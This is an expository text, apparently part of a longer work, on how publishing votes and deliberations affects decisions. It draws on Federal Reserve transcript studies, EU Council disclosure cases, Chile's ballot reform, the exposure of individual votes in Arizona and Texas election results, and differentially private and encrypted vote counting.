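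Hansen and colleagues compared what members said in the four years before the discovery with what they said in the four years after it. In the policy discussion, members made about 16% fewer statements after the discovery, asked 29% fewer questions and used 45% more numbers. These differences could have other causes, such as new economic problems or the light editing that transcripts received after 1993.

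Hansen and colleagues compared members with different amounts of Federal Reserve experience to isolate the effect of career concerns. Outsiders know less about newcomers, so publicity should affect newcomers more, as in the example of the veteran representative. The next table shows how the behaviour of a member with 20 fewer years of experience changed relative to a veteran's. The percentages are shares of the average before the discovery.

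| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | 48% more | 78% more |
| Statements made | No clear difference | 34% fewer |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | 52% fewer |
| Range of topics | Less like colleagues' | Narrower |

Newcomers brought more data and new topics to the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for in advance. In the discussion of policy, where members respond to the chair's proposal, newcomers spoke up less often and stayed closer to their colleagues' topics. Their estimated probability of not dissenting from Greenspan rose by about 3.5% relative to veterans. Publicity therefore seems to have increased both preparation and conformity. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the test with an invented discovery date of October 1990, they found almost no such differences.

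To weigh better preparation against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by whether other members later took up the topics that member had raised. Influence on influential colleagues counted for more. After 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the following meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how the researchers measured the similarity of topics. They conclude that better preparation outweighed the loss from conformity. This evidence is indirect, because colleagues may take up a topic without making a better decision about interest rates.

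In a 2008 study of the same event, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair. They compared the whole committee before and after 1993, so other changes may have contributed. Hansen and colleagues, using their own continuous measure, found no clear fall in dissent across the whole committee. When they used Meade and Stasavage's simpler coding to compare newcomers with veterans, the difference in dissent was not statistically significant. The evidence that newcomers prepared more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they dissented less.

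*Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026) examines an index that estimates disagreement from the language of the meeting transcripts. The index's average fell from 0.43 before the discovery to 0.24 afterwards, but the decline had begun in the early 1980s, so publicity cannot explain all of it. Less disagreement would matter if members change their minds when they hear one another, and *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes* (Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran, 2025) reports evidence from the transcripts that members learn from one another during meetings.

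Committee members still dissent when their votes are public. In July 2026, three members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee voted against keeping rates unchanged at Kevin Warsh's second meeting as chair. Burns (2026) reported in *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* that no chair since the 1970s had faced so much opposition so early. But nobody can tell how many would have dissented in a secret vote.

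### Publishing interests without attaching them to people

People who judge a panel may also want to know about its members' interests. Suppose 9 of the 21 people on a records panel used to work for A's vendor. The network could keep this secret, name the nine, or publish only the number. In *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) compare these options for experts who file named reports, care about their reputations and are reluctant to go against their own interests.

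Naming the nine conflicted experts gives them an excuse for bad recommendations. If one of them recommends A, readers give the recommendation less weight, but they also attribute it to her past job and so doubt her ability less if A turns out badly. Secrecy removes this excuse, and so does publishing only the number of conflicted experts. With the number published, readers also know how many recommendations for A to expect from conflicts of interest alone. An unexpected report then also changes readers' guesses about who the other conflicted experts are, which strengthens the reward for following the evidence.

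In a large panel where almost everyone follows their interests, the reputational reward for contradicting one's interest is four times as large under secrecy as under naming, and five times as large under a published count as under naming. Lukyanov and Salakhov also prove that, for any given set of reports, readers can learn as much about the right answer from the count as from the names. The auditor must publish the count only after experts have filed their reports, so that they cannot adjust to it. The method also fails if readers can work out the interests themselves. A former employer is often easy to look up, and a small panel makes guessing easier.

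### When the participants are governments

Governments' interests are often easy to guess, but their negotiating positions may not be. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers agree laws with the European Parliament, has fought in court to keep governments' names off published proposals. Member states take part in the Council as representatives of their citizens, so the argument for letting voters keep their choices secret applies poorly to them.

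In 2008 Access Info Europe, a group that campaigns for public access to information, requested a Council document containing proposed amendments to the EU's rules on access to documents. The Council released the proposals but blanked out the names of the governments that had made them. It argued that naming governments at an early stage would reduce their room to negotiate, because a government that abandoned a public position would face criticism at home.

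The EU's General Court rejected this argument in 2011. It held that citizens need to follow lawmaking in detail to exercise their democratic rights, and that the public can understand that a government may change an early proposal. It also found that the Council had not shown that releasing the names would cause specific and foreseeable harm. The Court of Justice dismissed the Council's appeal in October 2013, in case C-280/11 P.

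The Council's concern has some empirical support. Fehrler and Hughes cite a 2013 study by James Cross, which found signs that governments took more extreme positions in the Council when transparency was higher. Governments may do this to please voters, or because a position that is embarrassing to abandon gives them more bargaining power. Withholding governments' names would not necessarily make citizens better off, because a government could then tell voters that it opposed a law while supporting it in private.

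The ruling gave people access to names that appear in documents, but it did not require the Council to record them. In 2018 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, recommended that the Council systematically record which governments take which positions in its preparatory meetings. In 2023 the General Court again ruled against the Council, for refusing to release working-party documents about a company accounting law. Courts can require disclosure of a document, but governments can still move sensitive bargaining into phone calls and private meetings. Greenspan thought publicity would similarly encourage private talks before Federal Reserve meetings.

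### At once, after a delay or never

Immediate disclosure lets people question a representative while the decision can still change, but it also lets vendors, lobbyists and superiors apply pressure then. As the example of the two records systems showed, it can encourage representatives to conform because people see the vote before they know its consequences.

A delay can reduce both problems. If the clinics publish their representatives' positions after signing the contract, the losing vendor cannot change the result by pressuring individuals. If they wait a year, they can publish each vote alongside the number of records the system has lost, which gives representatives a reason to follow their evidence. But colleagues need the information before they next choose a representative. The presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks serve five-year terms, so the people deciding whether to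 reappoint them have seen almost none of the transcripts from the term they are judging. A delay also weakens discipline for people who expect to retire before publication.

The Federal Reserve announces its decision and the names of dissenting voters in an immediate statement, releases minutes without most speakers' names after three weeks, and publishes full transcripts after five years. The early records leave out much of the disagreement. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024) compares the statements with the transcripts and finds more dissent in the transcripts.

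The minutes still give the public useful information without naming everyone. Ortiz and Rodrigo found that disagreement that appeared in the minutes but not in the votes reduced the average loss of US growth forecasts by about 4%, compared with a model that already used 123 public data series. The committee's published projections brought no comparable improvement.

Delayed publication can also affect what an organisation publishes early. Across meetings, the correlation between disagreement in the minutes and in the transcripts was 0.81 before the 1993 discovery and 0.66 afterwards. Members may have become more guarded, but the minutes also changed format in 1993, so the two periods are not fully comparable.

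An organisation that never publishes positions avoids pressure on individuals and may get franker discussion, as Fehrler and Hughes found under secrecy. But outsiders cannot tell who prepared well or who ignored the people they represent. Those who would face scrutiny also have little reason to volunteer for it. The Federal Reserve, for example, began releasing minutes and transcripts in response to pressure from Congress (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*).

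How long to wait before publishing transcripts remains in dispute. *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, 2026) reports that Warsh has cut back the Federal Reserve's public guidance on interest rates, while Hetzel, a former official of the Richmond Federal Reserve, wants it to publish transcripts sooner to increase accountability. These positions are compatible, because a committee can say less about its future decisions while disclosing more about how it made past ones.

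## What published results reveal about voters and groups

A secret ballot protects people who vote only on their own behalf, since a vendor has no reason to pay $50 for a vote he cannot check. Voters must also be barred from showing their ballots, because otherwise a manager could demand to see one and treat a refusal as a vote for the other side.

### Landlords and votes in Chile

Open voting has often let employers control elections. Baland and Robinson (2006), in *Land and Power*, quote Lord Stanley's 1841 remark that people predicted English county elections by counting the great landowners and the tenants under them. In France before 1913, ballots often differed slightly in thickness, colour or size, so officials could see how someone had voted and tell his landlord or employer.

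Baland and Robinson explain why employers rather than parties usually controlled the votes. A landlord who cannot watch his workers all day pays them more than they could earn elsewhere, so they work hard for fear of losing the job. He can use the same fear to control their votes at little extra cost. A party buying votes would have to compensate each voter who opposed it in full for voting against his convictions.

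In Chile before 1958, each party issued its own ballot papers, so anyone voting Socialist had to ask for the Socialist ballot. Large landlords registered their *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on the estate, and went with them to vote. A law of May 1958 introduced a single official ballot listing every party. Baland and Robinson (2008) compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities.

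| Municipalities | Right-wing vote, 1957 | Right-wing vote, 1965 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer inquilinos than the median | 32.1% | 15.9% | −16.2 points |
| More inquilinos than the median | 49.1% | 18.8% | −30.3 points |
| Gap | 17.0 points | 2.9 points | −14.1 points |

The right lost votes everywhere, partly to the rising Christian Democrats, so its overall fall is weak evidence of the ballot's effect. Its extra fall of 14.1 points where inquilinos were common is better evidence. Inquilinos had about the same effect on the vote in 1949, 1953 and 1957 but a weaker one by 1961, which fits a sudden reform better than a slow decline in landlords' influence.

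Baland and Robinson could not observe how inquilinos voted or how many had registered, so they tried several assumptions about registration. The fall in the inquilinos' effect is clear under most of these assumptions, but not all. Other changes in the countryside between 1957 and 1965 may have affected inquilinos in particular. Even so, the study is unusually direct evidence that hiding votes can change who wins.

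### How a total can expose a voter

Published election results can reveal how people voted, even when they cast secret ballots. In almost every US state, anyone can look up who voted, and often in which precinct (the smallest voting district) and by what method. In *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2025) use "vote revelation" to mean linking a vote on an anonymous ballot to a named voter. If the ten people who voted in person in a precinct all chose the same candidate, publishing their total reveals how each of them voted.

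For a reporting unit of N voters, the expected number of people whose votes become public in this way is

E[R] = N × Σ w<sub>h</sub><sup>N</sup>,

where w<sub>h</sub> is the probability that a randomly chosen voter in the unit supports option h, and the sum covers all the options. The probability that all N voters choose h is w<sub>h</sub><sup>N</sup>, and when they do, the total exposes all N of them. The next table applies the formula to two options, with nobody abstaining.

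| Voters in the unit | Support split 50–50 | Split 70–30 | Split 95–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.016 | 7.2 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.6 |

When a unit votes unanimously, its published result reveals how every member voted. If 1,000 voters split 70–30 and are divided at random into units of five, this exposes about 170 of them on average. Units of 20 would expose fewer than one. But with a 95–5 split, even a unit of 20 has a 36% chance of being unanimous.

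The average split across an electorate can understate how many people's votes are exposed because everyone in their unit voted the same way. Suppose half the units support an option at 95% and the other half at 45%, for 70% support overall. Units of 20 then expose over 200 times as many people as they would if every unit split 70–30. Blank votes make exposure less likely, since a single one breaks unanimity. Kuriwaki and colleagues found far fewer potential revelations in votes on keeping judges, which about 40% of voters skipped, than in the presidential race.

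They distinguish three kinds of revelation, which a count in Clinic 2 can illustrate:

- **Public revelation:** if all 20 staff vote for A, anyone who knows who voted knows how each of them voted.
- **Local revelation:** if they vote 19 to 1, the lone supporter of B knows how all 19 colleagues voted, but nobody else can be certain. If they vote 18 to 2, B's two supporters must share their votes with each other to work out the rest.
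- **Probabilistic revelation:** after a 19 to 1 vote, an outsider can be 95% sure that any given member voted for A. Kuriwaki and colleagues use 95% as their threshold.

Better voting machinery cannot prevent any of these, because the result itself contains the information. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, therefore makes an exception in its definition of ballot secrecy for votes that people can deduce from the outcome and what they already know about others' votes. Under this definition, the 19 to 1 count does not breach secrecy, although the 19 voters may feel that it does.

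### Two million ballots in Arizona

Kuriwaki and colleagues measured how often published results could expose voters' choices in Maricopa County, Arizona, where 2,089,563 people voted in the 2020 general election. The officials' electronic record of the choices on each ballot let the researchers rebuild the results at any level of detail. They counted every voter who could have at least one choice exposed in any of roughly 60 contests, assuming that a snooper had a complete list of voters.

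| Voters with a choice exposed | Precinct totals | Totals by precinct and voting method | Individual ballot records |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone | 19 (0.0009%) | 1,088 (0.05%) | 3,492 (0.17%) |
| Additionally, to one other voter | 56 | 1,225 | 2,798 |
| With at least 95% probability | 51 | 1,132 | 3,829 |

Publishing every ballot would thus expose about three times as many people as the county's existing practice of reporting results by precinct and method. The extra exposure comes from the labels on each record, which show the voter's precinct, voting method and ballot style (the set of contests on the ballot). Totals broken down by the same three labels would expose exactly the same people. If ten people all vote for one candidate but split on a tax, their individual records do not show which of them voted for the tax.

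The risk fell mostly on two small groups. Some voters cast provisional ballots, for example because their names were missing from the precinct's list, and others could vote only in federal contests because they had not shown the proof of citizenship that Arizona requires for state contests. These voters cast 0.6% of the ballots but made up 86% of the voters exposed, because the county reported their votes in tiny units. More than one in five of them had a choice exposed, compared with about one in 4,000 other voters.

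Most exposed supporters of Joe Biden or Donald Trump had voted the same way as most of their neighbours, which may limit the harm, but exposed supporters of the Libertarian candidate had not. The county's 2022 primary, which had a third as many voters spread over the same number of precincts, was two to five times as risky. Kuriwaki and colleagues expect precinct totals to expose a larger share of voters in many other places, where precincts are smaller, and individual ballot records to expose a smaller share.

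Publishing individual ballot records also lets voters deliberately prove how they voted, a separate risk that these figures leave out. If ballots rank ten options, a buyer can ask for A in first place and assign each voter a different one of the 362,880 possible orders for the other nine. The buyer can then look for each order in the published ballots and refuse to pay if it is missing. Kuriwaki and colleagues consider this less pressing in public elections, since vote-buying is a crime and many states already let voters share photographs of their ballots. A private organisation's internal vote may not be covered by a law against vote-buying.

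### Hiding small units

The simplest remedy is to withhold details for small units. Laws in Nevada, New Mexico and Florida remove the voting method from a precinct's results when too few people used it, with thresholds of five, ten or thirty votes. Germany combines any precinct with fewer than 50 votes with another. *Cast vote records*, a database of American ballots from 2020, lists several possible precincts for some votes instead of the exact one.

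A unit's size is only a rough guide to whether its results reveal how people voted, since even a unit of 40 exposes every voter if it is unanimous, while a split unit of four exposes none publicly. In Maricopa, hiding details for units of five or fewer voters would have removed 65% of the public revelations. Removing all of them would have required a threshold of 31, which would also have affected more than 11,000 voters who were not at risk.

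Withholding one unit's result doesn't protect it if people can recover it by subtraction. Suppose the network publishes its total of 44 to 57 on the records system, along with the results for Clinics 1 to 4, which add up to 39 to 42. Readers can then work out that Clinic 5 voted 5 to 15. To protect one clinic's result, the network has to withhold at least two.

Kuriwaki and colleagues prefer to avoid creating small units. Officials could report provisional ballots with other in-person votes, group federal-only ballots across the county, draw larger precincts, or align district boundaries so that fewer precincts need several ballot styles. These changes can also reduce what officials learn, whereas officials can still see everything if results are withheld after the count. Governments can also add random noise to published totals, but that makes it harder to check who won.

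### Why publish the detail at all

Detailed results let people outside the government check a count by comparing the total posted at a polling station with the figure in the national results. In 2024, Venezuela's election board declared that the incumbent president had won but withheld the results from individual polling stations, which showed that he had lost. Kuriwaki and colleagues also cite a field experiment in Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. Researchers told the managers of some polling stations that someone would photograph their tallies and make them public, and this substantially reduced tampering.

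Published results can also reveal honest mistakes. Detailed returns from Palm Beach County, Florida, helped show that a confusing ballot design had misled enough voters to change the winner of the 2000 presidential election. But this does not mean that every ballot should be public. Polling-station totals were enough to contradict Venezuela's official result, and in Maricopa, precinct totals would have revealed how only 19 people voted.

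### Texas after its disclosure law

Texas went much further after 2020, when activists looking for fraud began requesting ballots from almost every county. The state had kept voted ballots private for 22 months after an election (Texas Tribune, 2024), but a 2023 law opened them after 61 days, with identifying details removed. According to the Odessa American's *Texas election law threatens voter confidentiality*, ballot images and electronic records became available the day after officials finalised the results.

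In May 2024 a news site published what it said was the primary ballot of a former chair of the Texas Republican Party, who neither confirmed nor denied that it was genuine. Reporters at The Texas Tribune and Votebeat, which covers elections, then showed that they could identify some voters' choices by combining public records, but they withheld the exact method. The risk was greatest in small precincts and low-turnout elections, as the formula predicts.

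Nearly 100 Texas counties let people vote at any polling place in the county, so a voter far from home may be the only person from her precinct at a polling place that day. Election officials have denied that the programme threatens secrecy. Whether it does depends on which other records they release, since matching a ballot to a voter requires both the polling place and the precinct.

State officials issued emergency guidance in mid-2024 telling counties to remove more information before releasing records. They also told counties to stop using electronic check-in equipment to print numbers on ballots. Counties then had to guess which details someone might combine to identify a voter. In Guadalupe County, the election administrator considered printing more than 80,000 ballots and blacking out details by hand. Activists objected that removing details would prevent their own audits.

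Courts have since dismissed two lawsuits over the problem without finding that ballots were safe. One activist claimed to have found a pattern linking 60,000 voters in Williamson County to their ballots, but reporters could not verify her method. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed her case as moot because of the ban on printing numbers, Votebeat (2026) reported. In March the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2026) dismissed a suit by three Harris County voters for lack of standing.

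New laws could both reduce and increase the risk that published results reveal how individuals voted. Adkins (2025), in *Election Advisory No. 2025-07*, summarises the main changes from that year's legislative session. One law requires counties to report provisional ballots with the other early or election-day votes, much as Kuriwaki and colleagues recommend. It also requires systems used from September 2026 to be able to report each candidate's votes at every polling place, which could create new small reporting units. Another law lets counties combine some precincts with fewer than 3,000 registered voters, although its stated purpose is to save money. The summary does not mention a proposal to make it a felony to obtain information linking voters to their ballots.

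Few Texans are likely to have had their ballots traced, but a worker who wrongly believes that his employer can find out how he voted can still be intimidated into obeying. In a US survey, *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy*, 36% of in-person voters thought elected officials could look up their choices.

### When the voter is a group

Clinic totals can hide how each member of staff voted and still reveal every clinic's position, as in the earlier example of Clinic 5's vote against A. Making clinics larger would protect individuals better but would not hide the clinic's position, because in a count of clinics each clinic is a reporting unit with a single vote, which is always visible in the unit's result.

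Publishing only a network-wide total may still reveal how individual clinics voted if their votes have different weights. In the two-stage vote weighted by staff numbers, A won by 60 to 41. Clinic 1 has 21 staff and the others have 20 each, so a total of 41 is possible only if Clinic 1 and one other clinic chose B. With weights of 1, 2, 2, 12 and 12, a result of 24 to 5 reveals how all five voted. *B-Privacy* (2025) studies this problem in votes where participants hold different amounts of voting power. The problem also affects liquid democracy if people know how many votes each delegate holds.

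The network could instead merge the ballots of Clinics 4 and 5 and publish a joint result of 16 to 24. Outsiders could no longer tell that Clinic 4 had narrowly favoured A while Clinic 5 had firmly rejected it. But if Clinic 4 knows its own count of 11 to 9, it can subtract it to learn Clinic 5's. This is local revelation between groups. Adding Clinic 3 gives a joint result of 27 to 33, and two of the three clinics would have to share their counts to work out the third.

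Merging also hides which group lost. Staff in Clinic 4 cannot tell from the joint result that most of their colleagues wanted A and that Clinic 5 outvoted them. If this happened on every decision, they might never have the evidence to support a complaint. American voting-rights cases similarly rely on detailed results to show that racial groups vote differently.

Merging totals also makes errors harder to find. Suppose a clerk reverses Clinic 4's count, recording 11 to 9 as 9 to 11. With separate totals, anyone who attended the clinic's count could spot the mistake. In the merged result, 16 to 24 becomes 14 to 26, which looks just as plausible. The pooled count favours B either way, but under two-stage voting the mistake changes the winner from A to B.

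The network could let an auditor compare each clinic's signed count with the merged figures, but staff would have to trust the auditor unless the network used a cryptographic proof of the count. It could also publish each clinic's totals after signing the contract, when pressure from a vendor can no longer change the decision.

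## Protecting inputs with random noise and encryption

Merging the results of Clinics 4 and 5 protects each clinic only from people who don't know the other's count, and someone at the network still sees both counts. Random noise can limit what anyone learns from a published result, no matter how much they already know. Encryption can let the network count votes without anyone seeing the individual votes.

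### A limit on what a result reveals

If a vendor knows that 100 of the 101 staff split evenly between A and B, he can work out from the winner how the last person voted. *Differentially Private Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example for committee elections. Any rule whose result depends on the ballots and not on chance has this weakness, because for some set of ballots, changing a single one changes the result.

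Differential privacy uses chance to limit the effect of each ballot. A method is ε-differentially private if, for any two profiles that differ in one person's ballot and any set O of possible results,

P(result in O, given the first profile) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(result in O, given the second profile).

Here ε measures how much can leak, not sampling error as in Qiu's formula, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Changing one ballot can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, and by at most about 2.7 at ε = 1. If the vendor thinks the last person is equally likely to have voted for A or B, he can be at most 73% sure of the vote after seeing a result published with ε = 1.

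Privacy leaks add up when a network publishes several results from the same ballots. Ten results with ε = 0.1 each have a combined guarantee of ε = 1, so organisations call the total they allow a "privacy budget". *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites much larger limits, 14 for Apple's iOS 10 and 43 for iOS 11. At ε = 14, one person's data can make a result 1.2 million times as likely, so the definition alone guarantees almost no privacy. The US Census Bureau also uses differential privacy, and NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines to help organisations judge software vendors' guarantees.

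### Naming the winner with a small chance of error

A standard way to choose a result privately is the exponential mechanism. It gives every possible result a score and picks each one with probability proportional to

exp(ε × score / (2Δ)),

where Δ is the most that one ballot can change any score. Better results are more likely, but none is certain.

*Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) bases the scores on the margin of victory, the smallest number of voters who could change the result by changing their votes. The true winner scores 0 and every other result scores minus the margin. One ballot can change the margin by at most one, so Δ is 1.

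In the vote on screen layouts, B won by 60 to 41, and ten people would have to switch to reverse that. With ε = 1 and only A and B as possible results, B has a weight of 1 and A has a weight of e<sup>−5</sup>, or 0.0067, so the mechanism selects B 99.3% of the time. The vote on records systems was closer, at 57 to 44, with a margin of victory of seven, so the mechanism selects the true winner 97.1% of the time.

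Hillebrand and colleagues proved that, with m options, the mechanism is wrong with probability at most γ whenever the margin of victory is at least

2 ln((m + 1)/γ)/ε + 1.

The formula uses m + 1 because some rules can return no winner. For two options, ε = 1 and a 5% chance of error, the bound is about 9.2. The layout vote meets this bound, but the records vote does not. The mechanism is still right more than 95% of the time on the records vote, which is possible because meeting the bound is sufficient for that accuracy but not necessary.

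The bound does not depend on the number of voters, so a margin of ten votes would also be enough in a country of millions. Adding options raises the bound slowly, to 11.8 for ten options and 20.8 for a thousand. Increasing privacy raises it much more, to about 83 with two options and ε = 0.1.

The margin a private method needs to be reliable must grow with the number of options, m. Suppose a method is reliable whenever the margin is at least t, and 2t voters all put the same option first. If they all switched to another option, that option would have to become almost certain to win. But changing 2t ballots can multiply its chance of winning by at most e<sup>2tε</sup>, so its chance before the switch must have been at least about e<sup>−2tε</sup>. The same is true of every losing option. Since their combined chance cannot exceed the allowed probability of error, γ, t must grow with the logarithm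 of m.

### When voters add the noise themselves

The exponential mechanism needs a trusted counter who sees every true ballot, an arrangement called central differential privacy. Under local differential privacy, voters randomise their own ballots before sending them, so the counter has no true ballots for anyone to steal or demand.

With two options, each voter can report their true choice with probability e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>) and otherwise report the other option. At ε = 1, 73% of reports are true on average. In the layout vote, B's expected count falls from 60 votes to about 55, and chance typically moves the count by four or five votes either way. B wins the noisy count about 84% of the time, compared with 99.3% under a trusted counter. In the records vote, the noisy count is right only about 75% of the time.

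Independent errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of voters, n. To be right 95% of the time at ε = 1, this method needs a margin of victory of about 1.6√n, or about 16 votes among 101 people and 1,600 among a million. Hillebrand and colleagues proved that no local method can avoid this √n growth when ε is small. But as a share of the electorate, the required margin falls from 16% to 0.16%, so local noise suits a country much better than five clinics.

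### The price of asking only once

Local noise requires larger margins when the voting rule needs more information. The next table shows how the margins required by Hillebrand and colleagues' methods grow with the number of voters, n, and the number of options, m, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Voting rule | Trusted counter | Voters add noise, one round | Voters add noise, several rounds |
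|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | log m | √n | √n |
| Plurality with a runoff | log m | m√n | √n |
| Condorcet (the winner must beat every other option head to head) | log m | m√n | √(mn) |
| Single transferable vote | log m | 2<sup>m/2</sup>√n | m²√n |

The single transferable vote (STV) with one winner is the same as instant-runoff voting. If voters report only once, they do so before anyone knows which options will be eliminated, so each voter must send noisy information about every set of options that might remain. With ten options there are 1,013 such sets, and one privacy budget has to cover them all, which makes each answer very noisy. With several rounds, voters need only report their favourite among the remaining options in each round.

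Each extra round also uses some of the budget. For the Condorcet rule, Hillebrand and colleagues therefore run a knockout tournament, which needs only about log<sub>2</sub>(m) rounds for m options, and then check the survivor against every opponent. Eliminating one option per round would use so much of the budget that asking repeatedly would bring no benefit. For STV, they prove that a one-round method needs a margin that grows exponentially with at least the square root of m, if the electorate is large enough and errors must be very rare.

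STV is also difficult for a trusted counter, for a different reason. The exponential mechanism needs the margin of victory, which is NP-hard to compute for STV, and Hillebrand and colleagues proved that even a useful approximation is NP-hard. They also showed that no fast private method can achieve the log m guarantee while making errors very rare at larger margins, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP. Running such a method many times on the same ballots would be a fast way to approximate the margin, because getting the same winner every time would indicate a large margin and any change of winner would indicate a small one.

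It is hard to count STV ballots both accurately and privately. Counting them is easy without privacy, and drawing a winner at random is perfectly private but inaccurate. The difficulty matters when there are many options. If 101 voters were choosing among only three records systems, a computer could work out the margin.

### Hiding a whole clinic

These guarantees protect one person's ballot at a time. If Clinic 1 wants to hide everything its staff submitted, the network has to limit the effect of changing 21 ballots at once. Each change can multiply a probability by e<sup>ε</sup>, so 21 changes can multiply it by e<sup>21ε</sup>. To protect the whole clinic at ε = 1, the network must use ε = 1/21 for each ballot.

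That raises the sufficient margin from 9.2 to about 173, although with 101 voters the margin of victory can never exceed 51. With this setting, the exponential mechanism would select the winner of the layout vote only 56% of the time. Even if all 101 staff agreed, it would select the option nobody wanted 23% of the time.

Missing a sufficient bound does not prove that every method would fail, but the definition of differential privacy sets a limit of its own. Consider any method that always names A or B, uses only the pooled totals and treats both options alike. Suppose it names B with probability p when B leads by 60 to 41. It must then name B with probability 1 − p when A leads by 60 to 41. Changing 19 ballots turns one result into the other, and all 19 could come from one clinic. Hiding a whole clinic therefore requires

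p ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>(1 − p).

At ε = 1, p is at most 73%. The same limit applies to a three-to-two count of clinics, because one clinic can reverse the result.

With stronger privacy, even a unanimous vote in a small group has little effect on the result. Li, Guo and colleagues proved that if n participants submit inputs and a private rule treats all options alike, no result can be more than e<sup>nε</sup> times as likely as another. For five clinics with ε = 0.1, the ratio is at most 1.65, so an option that all five supported would win no more than 62% of the time. For 101 individual ballots with the same ε, the ratio can be as high as 24,000, because many small effects can add up to a clear result while each stays hidden.

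### Properties that private rules lose

A private voting rule that treats options alike must give each of them some chance of winning, so it can elect an option that every voter ranks below another. This violates what social choice theorists call Pareto efficiency. In *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) measure how close a private rule can come to Pareto efficiency, using the minimum ratio of an option's chance of winning to that of an option every voter ranks below it.

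If all n voters submit the same ranking of m options, the top option can be at most e<sup>nε</sup> times as likely to win as the bottom one. That ratio is spread over m − 1 steps down the ranking, so the best possible guarantee is that each option is e<sup>nε/(m − 1)</sup> times as likely to win as the next. For 101 staff, ten options and ε = 0.1, that is about 3.1 times. An exponential mechanism that uses Borda scores guarantees at least 1.75 times.

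In a close election, a Condorcet winner, which beats every other option head to head, can lose that status when one person changes their ballot. A private rule therefore cannot guarantee that a Condorcet winner is more than e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely to be chosen as every other option. For a committee with k seats, justified representation requires that if at least 1/k of the voters all approve the same option, that group should not go entirely unrepresented. Li, Guo and colleagues found that a private rule likewise cannot guarantee that a committee meeting this requirement is more than e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely to be chosen as one that doesn't.

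Privacy also creates conflicts between properties that are otherwise compatible. The Condorcet criterion favours giving one option as much probability as possible, while Pareto efficiency also requires clear differences among the others. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that a private rule cannot reach the best achievable level of both at once.

One partial compensation is that a voter gains little by misreporting their preferences if one ballot can barely change the outcome probabilities. *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting* uses this to derive a formal limit on what strategic voting can achieve.

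### The privacy that ordinary uncertainty provides

Adding noise can occasionally change the announced winner, which is unacceptable in most important elections. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2018) make this objection in *How Private Is Your Voting?* and ask how much privacy an exact result already provides. Their answer depends on what an observer knows. The vendor who knew 100 votes could work out the last one from the exact result, but an outsider who knows none of them learns much less.

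The analysis assumes that people vote independently and that the observer knows only the probability of each possible vote. It measures leakage by δ, the largest change in the probability of any set of results when one person's vote changes. With two options and majority rule, δ is the chance that one vote decides the result.

| What the network publishes (101 voters) | δ if each voter has a 50% chance of choosing B | δ if each has a 60% chance |
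|---|---|---|
| The winner | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| The exact count | 8.0% | 8.1% |

By this measure, announcing only the winner reveals much less than publishing the count when one side is expected to win comfortably, but withholding the count brings no benefit when the election is expected to be close. With 1,001 voters who each have a 60% chance of choosing B, δ for the winner alone is below one in a billion. Liu and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of voting rules, the leakage from naming the winner falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, when all rankings are equally likely, and exponentially fast for almost all other distributions of votes.

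In a comparison of rules when all rankings were equally likely, Borda leaked the most information, followed by STV, maximin (which judges each option by its worst head-to-head result), plurality, and a rule under which each voter approves two options. In general, rules that use less of each ballot reveal less about it.

This kind of privacy needs no noise and never changes the winner, but it is weaker than differential privacy. Colleagues often know how some people voted, and people in the same clinic influence one another. δ also describes the risk before the count, so it does not help staff who turn out to have voted unanimously.

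### Adding votes without opening them

Liu and colleagues assume that a trusted authority collects the votes, but encryption can remove the need for one. In some systems, anyone can add up the encrypted votes, but only the holders of a secret key can decrypt them. In one common design, everyone knows a number g and a public key h = g<sup>x</sup>, where x is the secret key. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a huge prime, which makes x extremely hard to work out from h.

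1. A voter writes v = 1 for A or v = 0 for B, picks a secret random number r, and posts the pair (g<sup>r</sup>, g<sup>v</sup>h<sup>r</sup>) on a public board.
2. Anyone can multiply all the pairs together. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the result is (g<sup>R</sup>, g<sup>T</sup>h<sup>R</sup>), where R is the sum of the random numbers and T is the number of votes for A.
3. The key holders raise g<sup>R</sup> to the power x, which gives h<sup>R</sup>, and divide it out. This leaves g<sup>T</sup>.
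4. With 101 voters, T lies between 0 and 101, so a computer can find it by trying every value.

Anyone who holds the key x could open individual ballots, even though nobody needs to, so the system divides x among several trustees. If x is the sum of three shares, each trustee can raise g<sup>R</sup> to the power of their own share, and multiplying the three results gives h<sup>R</sup> without anyone assembling the key.

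A dishonest voter could encrypt 50 instead of 1, and dishonest trustees could announce a false total. Voters therefore attach a zero-knowledge proof that their ballot contains 0 or 1, without revealing which. Trustees also prove that they applied their shares correctly. Anyone can then check the whole count, a property called universal verifiability. Paper elections do not offer this, because an observer can watch only one polling station at a time.

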